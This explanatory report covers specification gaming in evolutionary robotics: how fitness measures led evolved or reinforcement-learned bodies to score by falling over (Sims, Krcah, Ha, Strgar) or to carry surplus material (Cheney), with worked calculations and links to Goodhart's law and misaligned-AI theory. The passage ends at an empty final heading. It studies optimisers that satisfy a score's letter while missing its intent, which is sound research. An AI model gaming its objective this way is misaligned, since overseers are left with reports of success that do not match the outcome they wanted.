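# Specification gaming in evolutionary robotics: how the fitness measure shapes evolved bodies

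## How does artificial evolution shape a robot's body, and what is a fitness proxy?

In evolutionary robotics, a computer program breeds robot designs. It tests each design in a population on a task, keeps the ones that score best, and makes altered copies of them to test next. ISAL, the International Society for Artificial Life, cites the work of Karl Sims as the first well-known example. In 1994 he evolved moving creatures made of rigid simulated blocks. Some researchers evolve only the controller, meaning the program, network or fixed rhythm that drives a robot's joints or muscles, and leave the body to an engineer. Others also evolve the morphology, which is the body's shape, size, materials, joints and limbs. Evolving both together is called co-optimisation, and the choice of score then affects what the robots look like as well as what they do.

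Most of this work happens in simulation, because a physics program can test thousands of bodies that nobody would have time to build. Evolution is no longer the only search method. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys over a hundred recent studies. Many of them supplement or replace evolution with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), simulators that can calculate how a small change to the body would alter the result, or large AI models. These methods still need a number to rank the robots.

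### One generation

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and selection, and that a computer can supply all three. The computer copies a genome, which is a data structure describing one robot, and alters the copy at random. It then applies a fitness function, a rule that scores each robot's performance in a trial, and uses the scores to select parents. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a horse breeder mating the fastest horses, because the rule reflects a human goal and natural selection has none.

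In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) evolved robots starting from 200 random genomes. Each genome was a tree with a head module at its root and rigid blocks and hinge joints branching off it. The left side of the robot mirrored the right. Every hinge swung back and forth in a sine wave, and the genome stored the width of each swing and when in the cycle it began. These waves were the robot's whole controller, and it had no sensors.

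The program built each robot in a physics simulator, set it down on rough ground and let it move for 30 simulated seconds. Its fitness was the distance it had moved forward. The program chose each parent in a tournament, taking the fittest of 20 robots from the population. Mutating the offspring's genome could add or remove up to three modules anywhere in the tree, switch the two sides between moving in step and moving alternately, or slightly change the sine waves. Once there were 200 offspring, they replaced all their parents in one version, while in another the best 200 of parents and offspring together survived. The cycle then began again.

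A new body often arrives with a controller that suits its parent better. For this reason de Bruin and colleagues also ran versions in which each robot had 30 trials to adjust its sine waves. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) goes further and trains a controller for every body by reinforcement learning, then ranks the bodies, keeps the top ones and mutates them. Wang and colleagues write this arrangement as two nested searches. If ω stands for a body, π for a controller and R for the fitness function, the program looks for

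ω* = argmax over ω of R(π*(ω), ω), where π*(ω) = argmax over π of R(π, ω).

One search finds the highest-scoring controller for each body, and the other finds the body that scores highest with its best controller. Both searches use the same R. If R rewards something the designer did not want, the controller learns to produce it, and selection then favours the bodies that make it easiest to produce.

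The fitness function does not explain every feature of an evolved body. In preliminary runs, de Bruin and colleagues found that robots kept growing unless their size was capped at 20 modules, even though the score did not reward size. They suspect that adding a module disturbs a working body less than other mutations do, so larger offspring more often perform as well as their parents. Researchers need to rule out such causes before attributing a strange body to the fitness function.

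### Encodings and body types

The encoding is the rule that turns a genome into a body. A direct encoding has a separate entry for each part, as in the trees of modules above. An indirect encoding uses a short description to generate many parts. The most important indirect encoding for this report is the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which computes the material at each point of the body from that point's coordinates.

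Stanley (2006), in *Exploiting Regularity Without Development*, introduced the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a network of simple mathematical functions that can describe a body without simulating the growth of an embryo. If x is the position from left to right across the body, a Gaussian function of x (a bell curve) peaks in the middle and falls equally on both sides, so any feature that depends on it is symmetrical. A sine function rises and falls at regular intervals, which produces repeated segments. Feeding one function into another can produce both patterns together, such as two mirrored rows of segments. Mutation changes the functions or the connections between them, so it can alter a whole region of the body at once.

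*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) compared the two kinds of encoding on soft robots made of voxels, small cubes of material, in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. The direct encoding stored five numbers for each position, one for whether a voxel was present and four that decided its material, for a total of 5,000. The other encoding used a CPPN, which received the three coordinates of each position and its distance from the centre. One output determined whether there was a voxel, and the highest of four others determined the material.

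Each version had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with a population of 30 robots. The CPPN robots moved much farther than the directly encoded ones, which barely improved. The CPPN robots had large patches of a single material, rather like muscle and bone, and all the voxels in a patch of muscle expanded together. The directly encoded robots still looked like random scatterings of material at the end, with neighbouring voxels working against each other.

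The CPPN is not the better encoding for every robot. In *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks*, Thomson, Hart and colleagues (2024) studied flat robots made of circles and rectangles. They found that the CPPN produced many poor local optima, designs that score badly but that small mutations fail to improve. An L-system, an encoding that grows a body by applying rewriting rules to symbols, was easier to search. Unlike Cheney's CPPN, however, theirs received no spatial coordinates, only a part's depth in the tree, the type of its parent and the angle of attachment, so it may not have produced the smooth patches that helped the soft robots. Because an encoding makes some bodies likely and others very unlikely before selection acts, a fair test of two fitness functions has to use the same encoding for both.

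Evolved bodies can be jointed or soft. A jointed body consists of rigid blocks and moves only where a hinge or other joint connects them. A soft voxel body moves because its material changes volume. Cheney and colleagues used two muscle materials, which swelled and shrank by 20 per cent in opposite phase, and two passive ones, soft and stiff. The rhythm was fixed, so the arrangement of the materials determined how the robot moved, and evolving the body meant evolving its gait. Either kind of body can have either kind of encoding. For example, *Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) uses a CPPN to lay out rigid bricks and joints, and *Morphological Cognition* (2025) uses one for flat robots made of square voxels.

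### How the score picks the parent

Suppose a population contains three robots and only the best one becomes a parent. In this invented example, robot A travels 10 metres and weighs 8 kilograms, B travels 9 metres and weighs 4, and C travels 5 metres and weighs 1. If fitness depends only on distance, A becomes the parent. Now suppose the fitness function also includes a cost term, which lowers a robot's score for the material, energy or parts it uses, or for its complexity. Here the cost term subtracts a fixed number of metres for each kilogram.

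| Robot | Distance, and score with no charge | Weight | Score at 0.5 m per kg | Score at 2 m per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| B | 9 | 4 | **7** | 1 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | **3** |

With a penalty of half a metre per kilogram, B becomes the parent, and with a penalty of two metres per kilogram, C does. With a penalty below a quarter of a metre per kilogram, A would remain the parent, because its extra metre would still outweigh the penalty for its extra four kilograms. The robots are the same in every column, but the penalty the designer chose determines whether the next generation consists of altered copies of A, B or C. Over hundreds of generations, small differences of this kind can lead a population to quite different bodies.

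Cheney and colleagues multiplied the distance a robot moved by 1 − n/N, where n was the quantity they wanted to discourage and N its largest possible value. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 places in the grid was credited with 60 per cent of the distance it moved. If the greatest possible weight were 10 kilograms, the same formula would give A 2 points, B 5.4 and C 4.5, and B would again be the parent.

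### Fitness proxies and specification gaming

Whether A, B or C should win depends on what the designer wants the robot for, but the program has only the score. A fitness proxy is a fitness function viewed as a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. For example, distance covered in 30 seconds is usually a reasonable proxy for being good at walking.

A fitness proxy is deliberately loose. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) argue that a fitness function should select for successful behaviour without specifying how the robot achieves it, because evolutionary robotics is meant to solve tasks whose solution the designer does not know. With the method left open, evolution will sometimes find one that does not serve the designer's purpose.

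Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score that matches the designer's aim in ordinary robots can stop matching it under selection, because selection favours anything that raises the score, even if it does nothing for the aim.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, roughly how often very large mismatches occur. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as keeping only the cases that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. This is close to what selection does to a population of robots, although mutation also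 keeps adding new designs. The comparison suggests why a single freakish body can matter so much, since even a very rare body becomes the parent if its score is far above the rest.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna, who also maintains a public list of cases, restricts the term to clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely suboptimal. Of the invented robots, C is slow and A is heavy, but both walk, so they are only weak solutions. A clear hack would be a fourth robot that stayed where it was and unrolled an eleven-metre arm. It would beat the other three if the program measured distance at the robot's foremost point and did not penalise weight.

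Many real cases are less clear. Krakovna and colleagues place gaming and welcome inventiveness on one spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell them apart. They also note that a strong search method may find a loophole that a weaker one misses. A run that produces only sensible walkers is therefore weak evidence that the fitness function is sound.

A high score can part company with a good robot through three different gaps:

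- **The measure rewards the wrong event.** The designer wants walking and the program measures speed, or height, or the position of the foremost point, which a robot can achieve in other ways. Sims's first land creatures, which gained speed by falling over, belong here.
- **The measure omits a cost.** The robot does the task, but with a body that is heavier, more complicated or hungrier for energy than the designer would accept. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this.
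- **The simulator computes the event wrongly.** An error in the simulated physics supplies a force or a speed that the real world would not, and the result is a simulator exploit.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves a theorem about an optimiser whose score counts only some of the attributes that people care about. If the optimisation converges, every uncounted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the optimiser has moved resources from those attributes to the ones that count. For a robot scored only on speed, lightness would be such an attribute wherever extra bulk makes the robot faster. An evolutionary search is not guaranteed to reach that extreme, and where bulk slows a robot down, selection for speed will keep it light without any penalty for bulk in the score.

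Researchers disagree about how to classify the exploitation of simulator errors. Krakovna and colleagues count it as specification gaming because the designer specified the task under a false assumption about the physics. Lehman and colleagues classify such cases separately from misspecified fitness functions. The separation is useful in practice because a misspecified fitness function needs to be rewritten, while a simulator error needs better physics code. Correcting the physics and running the same robot again will usually show which problem occurred. A robot that exploited a simulator error will lose its score, but a tower that scored by falling over will still score that way.

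## Why did evolution produce tall bodies that fall over?

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved block creatures to move over land and got towers that fell over. A network of simple computing units drove each creature's joints. The genome stored the dimensions of each block as numbers, so mutation could change a creature's proportions as well as add or remove limbs. A population usually held 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and the fittest of those had the most offspring.

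Sims used "walking" to mean any movement on land. He simulated gravity and a floor with friction, let each creature move for about ten simulated seconds, and used its average horizontal speed as its fitness. Lehman and colleagues report that he hoped for clever limbs or snakelike motion. Instead, the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over when the trial began. Some somersaulted, which carried them further.

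Sims mentions the problem in one sentence of his own description of the walking experiments, where he says it can be necessary to stop creatures from gaining speed by simply falling over. Lehman and colleagues described the tall bodies and somersaults in an account published 26 years later. That account is first-hand, since Sims was a co-author, but neither text gives the creatures' height, their scores or the number of runs that produced them. It is still possible to work out how much speed a fall of this kind produces.

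### How much a fall is worth

The simplest model of such a creature is a uniform rod standing on its end. Let its height be h and its mass m, and suppose that friction holds the base still, so that the rod swings down like a pole on a hinge. Its centre of mass starts at height h/2 directly above the base and ends on the ground, h/2 to one side. The creature has travelled h/2 without taking a step, and over a trial of T seconds its average ground speed is

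h / (2T).

We can find the speed of the fall from conservation of energy. The upright rod has potential energy mgh/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². When the rod reaches the ground, all of this energy has become rotational energy, ½Iω², where ω is the rate of rotation and I = mh²/3 is the moment of inertia of a rod about its end. Equating the two gives ω = √(3g/h). The tip is a distance h from the base, so it lands at hω = √(3gh).

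| Height of rod | Sideways shift of centre of mass | Time to fall | Speed of tip on landing | Average ground speed, 10 s trial | Average ground speed, 60 s trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.9 s | 5.4 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.5 m | 1.6 s | 9.4 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m | 2.9 s | 17.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 30 m | 15 m | 5.0 s | 29.7 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

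The falling times are for a rod that starts about six degrees from vertical. A rod that started closer to vertical would take longer to fall.

A falling rod's score is proportional to its height. A creature that walks at 0.3 metres per second covers 3 metres in a ten-second trial, so any rod taller than 6 metres beats it. In a 60-second trial the walker covers 18 metres, while the 10-metre rod still moves only 5, because a rod can fall only once. A longer trial therefore favours walking, but a tall enough rod still wins. The height it needs rises from 6 metres to 36, and evolution may reach that if nothing limits the size of the body. The time a tall rod takes to fall isn't much of a limit, since even a 100-metre rod starting from the same six-degree lean reaches the ground in just over nine seconds.

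The tip speed shown in the table did not directly increase fitness, because the tip is moving straight down when it lands and Sims ignored vertical motion. The sideways speed of the centre of mass is lower, peaking at √(gh)/3 when the rod has leaned over by 48 degrees. For a 10-metre rod, that is 3.3 metres per second. A creature that rolls on after landing, rather than stopping, can keep some of this speed. Two more seconds at 3.3 metres per second would add 6.6 metres to the 5 metres gained by the fall, which is probably why somersaulting increased fitness.

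Mutation could also produce tall bodies easily. Sims made the typical size of a random change proportional to the value being changed, so a 5-metre block could grow by half a metre as easily as a 50-centimetre block could grow by 5 centimetres. A tower only had to get longer, without the coordinated limbs and controller that walking required.

Size was also a handicap for walkers. Sims limited the force at each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the blocks on either side, as in real muscle, while a creature's weight depended on its volume. A walker ten times larger in every direction would have a hundred times the strength but a thousand times the weight, so it would have a tenth of the strength per kilogram. A tower does not need strength to fall, so this loss does not hold it back as it grows.

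A real rod would fall the same way, so the towers did not depend on a flaw in the simulator. In other runs, however, Sims evolved swimmers whose twitching exploited a flaw in the physics code.

### How Sims stopped it

Later accounts differ on how Sims fixed this. In some, he let each body settle before the trial began, while in others he made tall creatures start further away or limited their height. He published two sets of experiments in 1994, and most of the confusion comes from treating them as one.

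In one set of experiments, Sims scored each creature on its own for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. Before measuring a land creature's speed, he let it settle by running the simulation with no friction and no muscle force until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. A creature that could not stand without its muscles collapsed, and one that was already toppling finished its fall before the measurement started. Without friction, the floor cannot push a body sideways, so the base of a falling tall body slides out from under it and its centre of mass drops straight down, leaving the creature with no sideways speed to carry into the trial.

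In the other set, two creatures competed for a cube that lay between them. After eight simulated seconds, Sims measured the distance from the centre of the cube to the nearest point of each creature. If d₁ and d₂ are those distances, the first creature's fitness was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂),

and its opponent's was the same with the two distances exchanged. Suppose one creature fell so that its top came to rest half a metre from the centre of the cube, while its opponent was still 4.5 metres away. The faller would score 1.8 and the opponent 0.2. Since the distance ran to the nearest point of the body, a creature could reach the cube simply by being long.

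Sims called falling onto the cube inelegant and tried to prevent it in two ways. He let each body settle under gravity, as he had for the walkers, and he made tall creatures start further back. Each creature began behind an imaginary plane that sloped upwards away from the cube, and the program pushed the creature forward until it touched both the plane and the ground. Low creatures could fit closer to the foot of the plane than tall ones.

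The effect depends on the slope. If the plane rose at 45 degrees, a thin rod of height h would have to start a distance h behind the foot of the plane. When it fell forward, its tip would land at the foot, whether the rod was 1 metre tall or 20. With a shallower plane, taller rods would end up further from the cube after falling, while a steeper one would let them keep some of their advantage. Accounts in which Sims capped the creatures' height are therefore imprecise, because the rule allowed tall bodies but removed most of what they gained by falling.

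The sloping plane deals with a case that settling alone would miss. A block 10 metres tall and 1 metre wide, standing squarely on its base, topples only if something tilts it by about six degrees, so it would still be upright after settling. A creature of that shape with a foot that could kick could knock itself over once the trial began. Sims does not describe any creature that did this. His settled walkers shuffled, hobbled, crawled like inchworms or hopped, and some rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air.

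When scoring swimmers, Sims gave extra weight to speed in the last part of the trial so that a creature could not win with a single push at the start. On land, the same weighting would have lowered the score of a creature whose fall was over within three seconds. For future work, he suggested dividing the distance a creature travelled by the energy it consumed. Unless creatures were first allowed to settle on the ground, this measure would have made the problem worse, because falling uses almost no muscular energy and a tall body that fell over would have scored as a very efficient walker.

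### Krcah's jumpers

Height was a problem again in 2008, when Peter Krcah used a different simulator to evolve block creatures to jump. Lehman and colleagues, including Krcah, describe the two fitness functions he tried.

The first fitness measure was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. It usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was already high enough to score well without jumping.

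Krcah then tried to remove the creature's starting height from the score. The program identified the block closest to the ground at the start and measured how far above the ground that block rose. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block stayed where it was. Under this fitness function, some creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold. They were also extremely tall, and when Krcah watched them, he saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. As the body turned over, the foot, which was the block the program measured, swung up into the air.

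An invented example with three bodies shows what the repair changed: the ordinary jumper, a plain tower 70 centimetres tall, and a head on a pole of the same height. In this example, the jumper and the tower have their centre of gravity halfway up.

| Creature | First measure: highest centre of gravity | Second measure: height reached by the block that started lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, leaps 7 cm | about 14.5 cm | 7 cm |
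| Tower, 70 cm tall, stands still | 35 cm | 0 cm |
| Head on a pole, 70 cm tall, turns over | almost 70 cm | almost 70 cm |

Krcah's second measure removes the reward for standing still, but a tall body can still score points by turning over. The measure works only if the whole creature is off the ground whenever the block that started lowest is high in the air. That holds for the creatures he wanted, which stay upright, but a creature that turns over can lift its foot while its head rests on the floor. The longer the pole, the higher the foot goes.

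A body with a heavy head on a light pole is good at throwing its foot into the air, though poor at jumping. When the pole has turned upside down, its middle is at the same height as before, so turning it over takes no energy overall. The head has dropped from the top of the pole to the ground, and because it is heavy, it releases plenty of energy on the way down.

In 1994, Sims had scored jumping differently, by the maximum height above the ground of the creature's lowest part, presumably whichever part was lowest at each moment. A standing tower scores zero on this measure, as does a creature balanced on its head. Sims reports that it produced only simple jumpers, with less variety than he saw in swimming or walking. The measure could still be exploited. A tall creature with light legs could pull them up quickly at the start of the trial, so that for an instant every part was well clear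 of the floor, although its body was already falling. Letting the creature settle first would make this harder but not impossible, since a creature with a wide stance might settle without losing its height.

Krcah's scores were also easy to misread. The pole creatures scored much higher on the measure that Krcah had designed to prevent cheating, so someone who read only the scores would have concluded that the repair had worked very well. The creatures also moved energetically, which made them look less suspicious than a static tower.

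### Long legs without evolution

Search methods other than evolution also produce bodies that fall over. In 2018 David Ha used reinforcement learning to adjust a simulated robot's body and controller together. The program kept an average and a spread for every setting, and used them to generate each batch of robots instead of breeding new robots from earlier ones. It tested each batch, then shifted the averages and spreads towards the settings that earned more reward.

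One of Ha's robots, taken from a standard set of test problems, was a two-legged walker that had to cross terrain to reach an exit. The algorithm could change the length and width of each of the four leg parts, but in the main experiments only by up to 75 per cent of the original value. Within those limits, the walker learned to hop on its legs as if they were springs, and its average score rose slightly, from 347 to 359.

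Ha also reports that without the limits, the algorithm usually lengthened the rear legs early in training, so that the robot tumbled over further along the course. In another version, he multiplied each dimension by a lognormal factor, meaning that the algorithm varied the factor's logarithm. Logarithms of 1, 2 and 3 multiply a length by about 2.7, 7.4 and 20. This made it easier for the algorithm to arrive at an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit.

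Ha's system closely resembles Sims's, in which mutations also changed large dimensions by large amounts. But Ha's course had an end, so a walker tall enough to span it could finish with one fall. Allowing more time would not put such a walker at a disadvantage. A longer course would, but only until walkers evolved legs long enough to span it.

Ha's limits on leg length work differently from settling. The reward still favours falling, but the algorithm can no longer build a body tall enough to benefit from it. Ha accepts the restriction because a large rolling ball, though it would easily beat the best two-legged walker, would be useless to a game designer who wanted better proportions for an existing character. With these limits, the method can only adjust a design that somebody has already drawn.

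### Leaning towers

In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) trained every new body individually and still found towers. Better controllers might have been expected to prevent this, since a robot that had properly learned to walk would outscore one that fell. Each run had a population of 10,000 robots and lasted 1,000 generations, so it tested about ten million designs, compared with at most about 30,000 in one of Sims's runs.

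The robots were flat networks of springs joined at small masses, laid out on a grid of triangles. Some springs were motors that a neural network could lengthen and shorten, and the others were passive. The simulator was differentiable, meaning it could calculate the effect of small changes, and the program used this to improve each new robot's neural network 35 times. Every attempt lasted four simulated seconds, and a robot's fitness was the greatest distance its centre of mass moved in the right direction in any attempt. Parents and offspring then competed for the same 10,000 places in the next generation.

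Runs on flat ground often produced what Strgar and colleagues call "leaning towers", tall and unstable bodies that rocked until they tipped over. The short trials helped these towers, because four seconds gave other bodies little time to overtake a falling one. On flat ground the simulator also stopped any mass as soon as it touched the floor, so the foot of a tower could not slip, and the tower swung over much like the hinged rod in the calculation above.

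Training the controllers did not eliminate the towers because selection acts on the distance a body covers after training, and a tower already covers a fair distance by falling. Suppose a tower covers 5 metres this way. A mutant 10 per cent taller covers 5.5 metres and survives into the next generation. Another mutant has a wider base and the beginnings of legs, but it learns only a clumsy gait that covers 1 metre, so selection removes it, even though it might have led to an excellent walker after a hundred more mutations. For this reason, Strgar and colleagues describe the towers as a local optimum. Evolution can produce taller offspring more easily than it can rearrange the body and its motors into something that can learn to walk as far as a tower falls.

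The towers did not take over completely, and many of the best robots on flat ground had three or four legs and a real gait. The grid may have limited the towers because it was only 13 triangles high. Once a tower reached the top, it could gain nothing more by growing, whereas a walker could keep improving. Sims's creatures could have only a limited number of parts, but a single part could still become very long.

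Strgar and colleagues also found that the robots shrank, as measured by their number of springs. In the seven runs on flat ground, the average robot had 176 springs in the first generation and 63 in the last, and the largest robot's count fell from 363 to 84. The researchers attribute this partly to the leaning towers, which can be tall but have few springs if they are thin. On their grid, a strip two triangles wide and the full 13 triangles high contains only 53 springs, while a robot that filled the grid would have 453. The best robots in the last generation had 55 on average, but a small walker could have the same number, so it's unclear from the count how many of the survivors were towers.

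They offer two other explanations for the shrinkage. The first is that robots with fewer motors may be easier to train. To test this, they compared size with fitness in the 70,000 random robots that began the seven runs. The rank correlation was −0.08, where −1 would mean that the smaller robot always did better and 0 that size made no difference. This link is very weak, although a slight advantage can add up over 1,000 generations. The proportion of springs that were motors also rose during evolution, from 49 to 72 per cent, so selection did not simply remove motors. The second explanation is that large robots may have improved more slowly, because a useful new feature such as a leg needs more mutations on a large body than on a small one. All three explanations could be true, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed. Repeating the runs with Sims's settling period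 could show how much of the shrinkage came from the towers.

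## What happens to bodies when material costs nothing?

A tower can score by falling over instead of walking. Even a robot that walks well can have far more body than it needs if the fitness function ignores size. The best evidence for this comes from Cheney and colleagues, who compared encodings and also evolved soft robots under four fitness functions, one of which did not penalize material.

All four treatments used the CPPN encoding, and each had 35 runs with the same grid and population as before. In every trial the muscle voxels swelled and shrank ten times, and the program measured how far the robot's centre of mass moved. Fitness was this displacement in the first treatment, and the displacement multiplied by 1 − penalty / maximum penalty in the other three.

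One treatment penalised the number of voxels, and Cheney and colleagues compare this penalty to the effort of carrying weight. Another penalised the number of muscle voxels, which they compare to the energy an animal spends on contracting its muscles. The last penalised the number of connections, meaning faces that two neighbouring voxels share. They compare this to an animal overheating in a hot climate because it has little surface for its volume.

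The table applies all four fitness functions to two invented robots, one of 400 voxels and the other of 900. Both are solid slabs that cover the whole floor of the space, and half of each is muscle. The smaller is 4 voxels thick and the larger is 9. The maximum penalty here is that of a completely full space, which has 1,000 voxels and 2,700 connections.

| Fitness function | Share kept by 400-voxel slab | Share kept by 900-voxel slab | How many times as far the larger slab must travel to draw level |
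|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Cost for voxels | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Cost for muscle voxels | 80% | 55% | 1.5 |
| Cost for connections | 62% | 10% | 6 |

The muscle cost is much lower for these slabs, and it doesn't count passive material. The connection cost depends on shape as well as the amount of material. The thinner slab has 1,020 connections, but four separate sheets of 100 voxels each would have only 720 in total, plus a few to hold the sheets together.

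The voxel cost also rises steeply as a body fills the space. A robot that grows from 400 voxels to 500 has to travel 20 per cent further to keep its score, while one that grows from 800 to 900 has to travel twice as far. A robot that fills the whole space scores zero however fast it is. If distance grew with the square root of the number of voxels, the best body would fill the whole space without the voxel cost, but would have 333 voxels with it. If distance grew in direct proportion to the number of voxels, the best body with the voxel cost would fill half the space.

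### What evolved under each cost

Robots that evolved without a fitness penalty for material contained more voxels than the others. If the penalty had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a trillion times. Robots that evolved with a penalty for muscle contained more passive support material, which that fitness function did not penalize. This second difference is less certain, since one this large would arise by chance just under 2 per cent of the time if the muscle penalty had no effect.

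Cheney and colleagues also sorted the robots by how they moved. The L-Walker, which has a blocky, rectangular body that bends in the middle like a hinge into an L, was more common without a voxel cost. Inchers arched their backs like inchworms, and Push-Pulls drove themselves forward with a large hind leg. Three other gaits never appeared in the runs without a cost: the Jitter, which bounces a large back section up and down; the Jumper, which springs along upright; and Wings, which sweeps two arms out to the sides.

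The missing gaits are weaker evidence than the voxel counts. A gait that evolved in 8 per cent of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of not appearing in any of the 35. The researchers also classified the gaits by eye, although they wrote down definitions first and put every evolved robot online for others to check. Not all of the missing gaits were advanced. When Cheney and colleagues supplied one muscle material and nothing else, jumping and bouncing were the only gaits that evolved.

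Distances were similar across the four treatments, except that the robots with a muscle cost did significantly worse. It is unclear how much less distance they covered, because the graph shows distance while the text compares "final fitness values", which would include the penalty. Robots with a voxel cost used less material and travelled about as far as those without a cost, or further if the figures include the penalty, so the robots without a cost were using more material than they needed to cover that distance.

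### Are blocky bodies a failure?

Cheney and colleagues treat each penalty as a different environment, and don't present any of the results as gaming. They take the results as a sign that evolution can fit bodies to many kinds of pressure without making them much slower. On this reading, a blocky robot is well adapted to an environment with no penalty for tissue.

The researchers got the fast robots and the variety of forms they wanted. They also asked several scientists to design fast robots by hand from the same materials, and none of those designs scored higher than the evolved robots. An error in how the simulator set its time step gave some of Cheney's robots false speed, but a heavy walker does cover the distance.

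Whether the extra bulk is a defect depends on what the robot is for. An engineer who had to build a 900-voxel robot would pay for every voxel, so distance alone would be a poor fitness proxy. In a study of what evolution can produce in simulation, the bulk does no harm. The claim about diversity is limited, though, because much of the variety came from pooling the results of four fitness functions, and the treatment without a penalty lacked three of the gaits that appeared in the others.

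### How a body could grow to fill the space

Cheney and colleagues do not explain why robots evolved larger bodies when there was no penalty for using material. Their set-up suggests a possible explanation, though nobody has tested it on their robots.

Extra muscle can lengthen a robot's stride. The number of muscle cycles was fixed at ten, so a robot could travel further only by moving further in each cycle. If a voxel swells by 20 per cent in volume, each side lengthens by about 6 per cent. A row of five muscle voxels lengthens by about 0.3 of a voxel, and a row of ten by about 0.6. More muscle also pushes harder against the ground, but it adds weight, so the benefit may stop before the box is full.

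Without a fitness penalty for material, selection does not remove voxels that contribute nothing, because a mutant without them scores the same as its parent. A mutant with more useless voxels also scores the same, so the lack of a penalty permits surplus material but does not favor it. For surplus to build up, something else must make additions more common or more successful than removals.

The edge of the space then gives a large body its flat sides. A CPPN can compute a material for any coordinates, but the program uses it only for points inside the 10 × 10 × 10 space. Suppose a CPPN describes a solid ball that just touches the six walls and fills about half the space. If mutations keep enlarging the ball, the walls cut it off. Once its radius has grown by 73 per cent, it reaches the corners and the robot is a cube, although no part of the fitness function in this example favours cubes.

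The voxel counts fit this account but do not confirm it. A direct test would be to delete voxels from finished robots and run the robots again to see which voxels helped. Another would be to enlarge the space and check whether the bodies grew too.

### Did the robots start out as boxes?

A rival explanation is that the robots were solid from the beginning. Cheney and colleagues' algorithm starts with very simple CPPNs and adds to them over time, and they note that the early networks produce simple geometric patterns. *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments* (Corucci, Cheney and colleagues, 2017) used the same kind of encoding and found that full cubes were extremely common early in evolution.

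In Corucci's version, a position contains a voxel if one of the network's outputs is zero or more. A simple network may give a positive number everywhere, which makes a full cube, or a negative number everywhere, which makes no robot. If that output changes sign once across the space, the result is a block with a piece sliced off. A body with four legs needs a more complicated pattern.

Corucci and colleagues tracked the change in body shape with a branching index, which is 1 minus the robot's volume divided by the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses it. A full cube scores 0, and a body with legs or hollows scores higher. In the robots they examined, the index rose during evolution although no objective rewarded it, and the early cubes gave way to bodies with limbs. But their algorithm also favoured robots with fewer voxels, so the experiment cannot show whether the cubes would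 have disappeared without that preference.

The encoding alone cannot explain Cheney's results, because all four treatments used it and only the fitness function differed. But both explanations may be partly right, since populations could begin with nearly solid bodies that selection shrinks only if material has a cost. In that case, the robots evolved without a cost stayed close to their starting shape rather than growing into boxes. Voxel counts from every generation would settle this, because without a cost they would start low and rise if the robots grew into boxes, and start high if the robots were nearly solid from the beginning. Cheney and colleagues report the counts only for evolved robots.

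### Growth that the score does not reward

The jointed robots of de Bruin and colleagues kept growing until the researchers capped their size, possibly for a third reason. The researchers suspect that adding a module disturbs a body less than other mutations do. Consistent with this, robots that had just gained a module became parents more often than others in the preliminary runs.

Suppose mutation adds a module to 100 offspring and removes one from another 100. If 40 of the enlarged robots still walk well enough to become parents, but only 20 of the reduced ones do, two-thirds of the robots selected are larger than their parents. The average body grows even though mutation adds and removes modules equally often and a larger robot walks no better than a smaller one.

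De Bruin and colleagues give no figures for the growth, and their main experiment could show little of it, because the first robots already had 15 to 20 modules and the program rejected any mutation that took a robot above 20. They chose this limit to keep the robots practical to build. Choosing parents at random would test their suspicion. This kind of growth depends on selection, so it should then stop, whereas an encoding that favours solid bodies would keep producing them.

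Robots do not always grow larger when nothing penalizes them for using more material. The flat spring robots of Strgar and colleagues shrank by almost two-thirds on flat ground, although their fitness function did not penalize springs.

A square or bulky body does not always mean that extra material went unpenalized. *Reinforcement learning for freeform robot design*, a 2023 paper on shaping robots by trial and reward, describes an earlier system whose two-dimensional robots consisted of 49 elastic voxels. That system changed the robots' elasticity and motor layout, but their bodies stayed square, and the paper says it was unclear whether the system varied their shape at all. In Corucci's experiments, the algorithm favoured smaller bodies, but the best land robots of middling stiffness still needed a lot of material to hold up their weight.

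### What free material means for claims about animals

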